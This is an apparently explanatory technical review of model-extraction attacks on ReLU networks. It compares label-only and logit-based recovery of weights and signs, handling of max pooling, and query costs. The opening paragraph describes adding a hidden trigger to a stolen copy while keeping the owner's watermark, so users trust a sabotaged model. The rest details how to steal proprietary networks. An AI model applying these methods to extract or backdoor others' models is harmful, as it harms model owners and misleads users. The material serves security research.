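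Li and colleagues also looked at what happens to watermarks, which owners put into a network to prove that a copy is stolen. A common method is to train the network to give unusual answers to a few secret inputs. The extracted copies kept the watermark, as expected of copies that behave exactly like the original. But Li and colleagues could also add a hidden trigger that made a copy misbehave on inputs they chose, without erasing the watermark. Users might then trust a sabotaged copy because it seems to come from the original owner.

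### Why max pooling is harder

Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each block, which creates a new kind of bend and hides some of the old ones. Take a kernel (1, 2) that slides over three inputs and produces two neurons:

z₁ = x₁ + 2x₂

z₂ = x₂ + 2x₃

The pooled output is the larger of ReLU(z₁) and ReLU(z₂). Three things can happen:

- At (2, −1, −1), z₁ is 0 and z₂ is −3. The output changes slope when the first neuron switches, and the bend reveals its weight vector, (1, 2, 0).
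- At (−2, 1, 2), z₁ is 0 again but z₂ is 5. The output is 5 whether the first neuron is on or off, so there is no bend.
- At (1, 1, 1), both neurons are on and tie at 3. The output changes slope because the larger value now comes from the other neuron. The bend reveals the difference (1, 2, 0) − (0, 1, 2) = (1, 1, −2), which is not the weight vector of any neuron.

An attacker who treated the tie as an ordinary dual point would recover a neuron that doesn't exist, but a tie is just as useful if the attacker recognises it. For an unknown kernel (c₁, c₂), the two weight vectors differ by (c₁, c₂ − c₁, −c₂). Setting this equal to (1, 1, −2) gives the kernel (1, 2), up to scale.

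To tell the cases apart, Zirui Chen and colleagues estimate the weight vector from a single dual point, as in their grouping method for fully connected layers, and check which entries are zero. A kernel covers only a small patch of a real picture, so the nonzero entries show which neuron switched or which two neurons tied. The attacker can then combine equations from the whole layer, because the same kernel is the unknown in all of them.

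This means the attacker needs far fewer dual points. A layer with one kernel, 36 neurons and nine blocks of four has 36 kinds of ordinary bend and 54 kinds of tie, so an attacker who required two dual points of the same kind might have to collect 91.

Max pooling makes the signs easier to recover. At (2, −1, −1), the first neuron's input is zero and the output bends, so the second neuron's input can't be positive. The kernel (1, 2) satisfies this by giving the second neuron an input of −3, but (−1, −2) would give +3, so the attacker can reject it after a single dual point, without voting.

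In August 2026, the team used this method to recover both convolutional layers of a LeNet-5 with max pooling. The attack used only labels and took 12.7 hours, and the largest parameter error was about 10⁻¹¹. The team used their own estimate of the first layer to attack the second, which they had not done in their tests on fully connected networks.

The extraction did not include the fully connected layers that follow the convolutional ones. In the standard LeNet-5, the two convolutional layers contain 2,572 of about 61,700 parameters, or 4%. To extract the rest, an attacker would still have to recover the sign of every neuron separately.

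### When the architecture is unknown

Shen and colleagues' attack on networks of unknown architecture needs the raw outputs. They guess the width of a layer, starting at 1, and increase the guess until one of two signals shows that it is right.

One way to detect that the attacker has guessed too many neurons for a layer is to check the recovered weights of the next layer. The next layer doesn't use the false neurons, so its weights on them are zero. If the layer has two real neurons and the attacker guesses three, for example, a next-layer neuron might have the weights (1, 1, 0). The number of zeros at the end equals the number of false neurons.

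The other signal appears during sign recovery, where the attacker compares the network's output at one input with its outputs at two others. If the guessed width is right, exactly one of the two pairs has equal outputs. If it is too small, neither pair does. This test is useless with labels, because most pairs of different outputs give the same label. The zeros might still work with labels, since label-only attacks also recover signatures, but Shen and colleagues developed and tested the method with raw outputs.

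The only proposal for finding a network's layer widths and depth from labels alone comes from Carlini and colleagues, and it is untested. The attacker would count the distinct neurons in each layer and keep adding layers until every dual point belongs to a known neuron.

The neuron count could easily be wrong. If Ito and colleagues had relied only on the rank test, and it had made no mistakes, they would have counted 15 neurons in each of three layers of the MNIST network with six hidden layers. Missing a persistent neuron does harm, although missing a dead one doesn't. False groups that pass the rank test would make a layer look wider than it is, and badly measured dual points that match no neuron could suggest an extra layer.

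The table compares the main label-only attacks on networks with more than a few hidden neurons. In every attack, the attacker knew the architecture. A name such as 784-16×4-10 means 784 inputs, four hidden layers of 16 neurons and ten logits.

| Attack | Architecture | Also given to the attacker | Recovered | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, original experiment | 3072-256×3-64-10, trained on CIFAR-10 | Gradients, grouping, exact earlier layers, dual points for the sign test | Signatures and all 832 signs, in separate tests | Usually 18 or more correct bits per weight; comparison with true signs |
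| Zirui Chen and colleagues | Same network | Gradients for finding dual points, exact earlier layers | 494 of 512 signatures in the first two layers | Largest parameter error about 10⁻⁷ |
| Zirui Chen and colleagues | 64-64×4-10, trained on MNIST | Exact earlier layers | All signatures in two layers, 26 of 64 in the third | Largest parameter error about 10⁻¹¹ |
| Carlini and colleagues, extended version | 32-32×3-10, constructed with orthogonal weights | Nothing | Whole network | Completed end-to-end attack, as described by Ito and colleagues |
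| Ito and colleagues | 784-16×4-10 and 784-16×6-10, trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | Nothing | 316 of 320 hidden neurons and the output layers | Weight vectors within 0.00001; 98.5% to 100% agreement on Gaussian noise |
| Li and colleagues | Small convolutional networks with average pooling | Nothing, but the retained-candidate assumption must hold | Whole networks | 100% prediction fidelity |
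| Zirui Chen and colleagues | LeNet-5 with max pooling | Nothing | Both convolutional layers | Largest parameter error about 10⁻¹¹ |

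## Query costs with labels and with scores

Ito and colleagues used about 5.3 billion labels to extract a network with 13,546 parameters. In 2020, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov had extracted a network with 100,480 parameters using about 3 million queries, each of which returned the logit. Part of this gap comes from seeing only labels instead of scores, and the rest comes from differences between the two networks, mainly their depth.

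### The price of one measurement

An attacker who sees logits can measure the gradient at a point with d₀ + 1 queries. One query is at the point itself, and the others are each a small step away along one coordinate. The network is affine inside a cell, so the result is exact apart from rounding. With labels, the attacker needs a bisection for every component of the boundary normal except the reference. For 784 inputs and 50 queries per bisection, that makes 785 queries with logits and about 39,000 with labels. The ratio is close to the number of queries per bisection, log₂(1/ε), however many inputs the network has.

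Logits also give more information per query. Each answer contains all the logits, so in a ten-class network the same 785 queries give ten gradients. The 39,000 labels give one normal vector, for one pair of classes, without its length.

The missing length makes labels more expensive again. At a critical point of a first-layer neuron, an attacker with logits can measure the gradient on both sides and subtract one from the other to get the neuron's weights. This takes

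2(d₀ + 1) = 1,570 queries

with 784 inputs. An attacker with labels needs two dual points of the same neuron and two normals at each, which takes

4(d₀ − 1) · log₂(1/ε) ≈ 157,000 queries,

or 100 times as many.

Even finding the point takes fewer queries with logits. Along the line x₂ = ½ in the toy network, the logit is −½ with slope 0 at x₁ = −1, and ½ with slope 1 at x₁ = 1. If there is only one kink between these points, it must be where the two lines meet, at x₁ = 0. The attacker queries that point and gets the predicted value of −½. This finds the kink in five queries, without bisection. If the value were different, there would be more than one kink, and the attacker would split the interval and try again.

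### Where the useful points are

An attacker who sees logits can use any critical point, but one who sees only labels is limited to critical points on the decision boundary, called dual points. In the toy network, every point on either axis is a critical point, but only (1, 0) and (0, 1) are dual points.

In a larger network, the activation boundary of each first-layer neuron is a hyperplane, and almost every straight line crosses it. A single long line therefore contains a critical point for nearly every first-layer neuron, and the logits have a kink at each critical point that affects the output. Labels change only where the line crosses the decision boundary, which may happen only a few times and almost never exactly at a bend. An attacker who sees only labels has to walk along the decision boundary and accept whichever neuron causes the next bend.

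The attack needs many queries because the attacker measures two full normals at each bend before knowing which neuron the bend belongs to, and many bends provide no new information.

Some neurons never bend the boundary. One example is the toy network's extra neuron, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 10), with an outgoing weight of −2. Along the diagonal x₁ = x₂ = t, the logit rises with slope 2 until t = 5 and then falls with slope −2. The kink is clearly visible in the logits, but the label is "yes" on both sides of it, so no number of labels collected there would reveal it.

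### Reading signs from the logits

Finding the active side of a neuron also takes far fewer queries with logits. At the point (3, 0) in the toy network, where the second neuron switches, the logit is 2. A step of 0.01 up raises it to 2.01, and a step of 0.01 down leaves it at 2, so the neuron is active above the axis. This takes three queries, while with boundary walking one has to infer the same difference from the distance to a later bend.

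Canales-Martínez and colleagues call this test the neuron wiggle. In a larger network, the step also changes other neurons, which may cancel the target neuron's effect on the output. The attacker therefore chooses the step that changes the target's input most, takes the side with the larger output change as the active one, and repeats the test at other critical points. In their experiments, 200 points per neuron were enough outside the last hidden layer. Each point takes three queries, so the test uses 600 queries per neuron, not counting the search for the points.

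The test is less reliable in the last hidden layer because the map from there to the output is fixed. A neuron with a very small outgoing weight hardly affects the output at any input, so more votes don't help. For this layer, Canales-Martínez and colleagues use changes of slope at many inputs to set up linear equations for the outgoing weights. Solving these equations gives all the signs at once.

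They also have an exact method for layers that narrow enough, which Canales-Martínez and Santos later adapted to labels. With logits, each small step inside a cell gives one linear equation, so a layer of 256 neurons needs 256 steps and one query at the starting point. With labels, the equivalent of each step is finding a whole boundary normal.

### What attacks with scores have achieved

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov extracted their largest network, 784-128-1, in under an hour with 2^21.5 queries, about 3 million. The worst-case error in the copy's logit was about 3 × 10⁻⁸. For a deeper network, 80-40-20-1, they needed 2^18.5 queries, about 370,000, and the error was below 10⁻¹². These networks are small because the attack tried every combination of signs in a layer, which takes exponential computing time.

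Canales-Martínez and colleagues removed that search in 2023. They recovered the signs of all 2,048 hidden neurons in a CIFAR-10 network in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. The network had 3,072 inputs and eight hidden layers of 256 neurons. They used the neuron wiggle for the 1,536 neurons in six of those layers, which by the count above required about 920,000 queries in addition to those used to find the critical points. The experiment covered only signs, so it was not a complete extraction.

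Tang and colleagues report that Foerster, Mullins and colleagues later found that the wiggle left many signs uncertain, even when they tested more critical points. In *Beyond Slow Signs in High-Fidelity Model Extraction* (2024), Foerster, Mullins and colleagues went back to trying combinations of signs for the uncertain neurons.

*Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2026) reports the current end-to-end result with logits. It extends practical extraction from about three hidden layers to eight by addressing two problems in earlier attacks. In deeper layers, the equations for a neuron's weights often had too many solutions, and attackers mistook critical points of neurons in later layers for those of the current layer.

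For the signs, they combined the wiggle with the linear equations. Tang and colleagues based their combined label-only method on this idea.

### The totals side by side

The table shows query totals for attacks that use logits and attacks that use labels. Parameter counts for the two networks attacked with logits exclude the biases.

| Attack | Answers | Network | Parameters | Queries | Queries per parameter |
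|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | Logits | 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 3.0 million (2^21.5) | 30 |
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | Logits | 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | 0.37 million (2^18.5) | 92 |
| Chen and colleagues | Labels | 784-2-1 | 1,573 | 1.3 million (2^20.3) | 830 |
| Chen and colleagues | Labels | 25120-4-1 | 100,489 | 107 million (2^26.7) | 1,100 |
| Tang and colleagues, signs only | Labels | 64-96×3-32-10 | 28,298 | 440 million (2^28.7) | – |
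| Tang and colleagues, signs only, estimated | Labels | 192-64×8-10 | 42,122 | 2.3 billion (2^31.1) | – |
| Ito and colleagues | Labels | 784-16×4-10 | 13,546 | 5.3 billion (2^32.3) | 390,000 |
| Ito and colleagues | Labels | 784-16×6-10 | 14,090 | 106 billion (2^36.6) | 7.5 million |

The networks attacked with labels all have different architectures from those attacked with logits. The two closest in size have about 100,000 parameters each, and the label-only attack took 36 times as many queries as the logit attack. The label-only attack had one advantage in this comparison, because its network had four hidden neurons instead of 128. It also produced a less precise copy, with a guaranteed error bound of about 0.0001 in the logit.

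A label-only attack on the 784-128-1 network would need far more queries than one using logits. All the bends in that network come from first-layer neurons, and the attacker needs two dual points from each neuron. If all 128 neurons turned up equally often, this would take about 900 random dual points. That makes 70 million queries at the bisection formula's 78,000 per dual point, or 240 million at the 266,000 that Ito and colleagues actually needed. The label-only attack would therefore need between 24 and 80 times as many queries as the one using logits, provided that no neuron is unusually rare on the decision boundary.

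So hiding the scores seems to multiply the number of queries by less than 100 for networks with one hidden layer. The billions of queries in the last rows of the table need another explanation.

### What the sign totals include

Tang and colleagues count only the queries for sign recovery and assume that the attacker already has the dual points. They counted the queries on the MNIST network, but for the CIFAR-10 network they computed the normals from the known weights and estimated how many queries an attacker would have needed.

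Their CIFAR-10 total of 2.3 billion queries covers 200 dual points for each of 512 neurons, or about 23,000 queries per dual point. With 192 inputs, measuring two normals takes 382 searches, or 60 queries per search. The same calculation gives 54 for the MNIST network. Nearly all the queries are therefore used to measure two normals at each dual point. Signature recovery requires these measurements anyway, so Normal Alignment adds almost no queries to a complete attack. Ito and colleagues report zero additional queries for their sign recovery for the same reason.

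Boundary walking needs its own queries. With 1,000 dual points per neuron, Tang and colleagues estimate a total of 48 billion queries for the CIFAR-10 network, or about 94,000 per dual point. The neuron wiggle needs three queries at a critical point. On the MNIST network, boundary walking took 1.8 billion queries. It used slightly fewer per dual point than Normal Alignment, partly because the team abandoned many walks early.

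### Where 5.3 billion queries go

The network 784-16-16-16-16-10 has

(784 × 16 + 16) + 3 × (16 × 16 + 16) + (16 × 10 + 10) = 13,546

parameters. Ito and colleagues collected 20,000 dual points at an average of about 266,000 queries each:

20,000 × 266,000 ≈ 5.3 billion.

The later steps, checking false candidates and looking for missing weights, took about 843,000 queries, roughly as many as it takes to collect three dual points. Collecting dual points accounts for 99.98% of all queries on this network and at least 99.8% on each of the four extracted networks.

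Finding a dual point takes more queries than the formula predicts, partly because the attack measures one normal before the walk, so that the walk stays on the boundary, and then one on each side of the bend. These three normals would take about 117,000 queries. The remaining queries probably go to the walk, failed attempts, and long searches along coordinates where the normal has only a small component.

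The number of queries needed to find a dual point grows in proportion to the number of inputs. Chen and colleagues attacked networks with two hidden neurons on both MNIST, which has 784 inputs, and CIFAR-10, which has 3,072, or 3.92 times as many. At the same precision, the number of queries typically rose by the same factor, from 1.3 million to 5.1 million.

Depth affects the number of dual points rather than the queries per point. For the networks with six hidden layers, Ito and colleagues used 400,000 dual points, 20 times as many as for four layers, and each still took about 264,000 queries. Total queries rose from 5.3 billion to 106 billion, although the two extra layers added only 544 parameters.

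The team chose how many dual points to collect, and smaller collections might have been enough, so that increase doesn't show how fast the number of queries must grow. But some increase was necessary, because 20,000 dual points could leave neurons missing in the six-layer networks. Persistent neurons, which none of these networks had, could make the number of queries grow exponentially for random search.

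Both effects would matter for the CIFAR-10 network with 935,370 parameters. One million dual points would take about 300 billion queries by the formula, or about a trillion with the overhead seen in Ito and colleagues' experiments.

At 1,000 queries per second, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov's 3 million queries would take 50 minutes. The label-only attack would take two months for four hidden layers and more than three years for six. A trillion queries would take 32 years. An attacker running a copy of the model on their own hardware could go much faster by sending queries in parallel, but the owner of an online service would have plenty of time to notice an attack.

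### How far this is from the minimum

Counting bits, as for the CIFAR-10 network, gives a rough lower limit. Ito and colleagues recovered the hidden weight vectors to within about 0.00001, which corresponds to roughly 17 binary places. If every parameter required 17 bits and every label gave the full 3.3 bits, the attacker would need

13,546 × 17 / 3.3 ≈ 70,000 queries.

The actual attack used about 77,000 times as many. On average, each label contributed about 0.00004 bits to the final answer.

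No attack is likely to get close to the minimum of 70,000 queries. A query in a bisection usually has only two possible answers, so its label gives at most one bit, which alone raises the minimum to 230,000. The attacker would also have to find inputs that divide the remaining possible networks evenly, and that could take an impractical amount of computation.

Other simplifications make the limit too high. The network has symmetries, so the attacker doesn't need every parameter. Trained weights are also partly predictable. These corrections are probably small compared with a factor of 77,000.

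Most of that factor comes from measuring far more numbers than the network has parameters. Two normals at each of 20,000 dual points have about 31 million unknown components, or 2,300 for every parameter. Each component took an average of 170 queries, while the counting limit is about 5.1 per parameter. Multiplying 2,300 by 170/5.1 gives the factor of 77,000.

The extra measurements are mostly for the later layers. The first layer contains 12,560 of the 13,546 parameters, and in principle two dual points for each of its 16 neurons are enough to recover the weights. Those 32 dual points would take 8.5 million queries, less than 0.2% of the total. Nearly all the other dual points are used to recover the remaining 986 parameters, but each one still requires queries for 784 coordinates.

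Much of this cost looks avoidable. Once the attacker knows the 16 first-layer weight vectors, a boundary normal has at most 16 unknown coefficients, and its length is arbitrary, so 15 well-chosen searches are enough instead of 783. If each search still took 170 queries, 20,000 dual points would cost

20,000 × 2 × 15 × 170 ≈ 100 million queries,

plus the cost of recovering the first layer in the usual way. Errors in the first layer would then affect every later normal, so the attacker would have to recover it very precisely.

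The attack by Ito and colleagues can't save queries this way because it collects all its initial dual points before recovering any layer. The saving would also be smaller for a wide first layer. With 3,072 inputs and 256 first-layer neurons, it would be a factor of about 12, or 24 if half of those neurons were off at each point. Ito and colleagues describe collecting dual points with fewer queries as an important task for future work.
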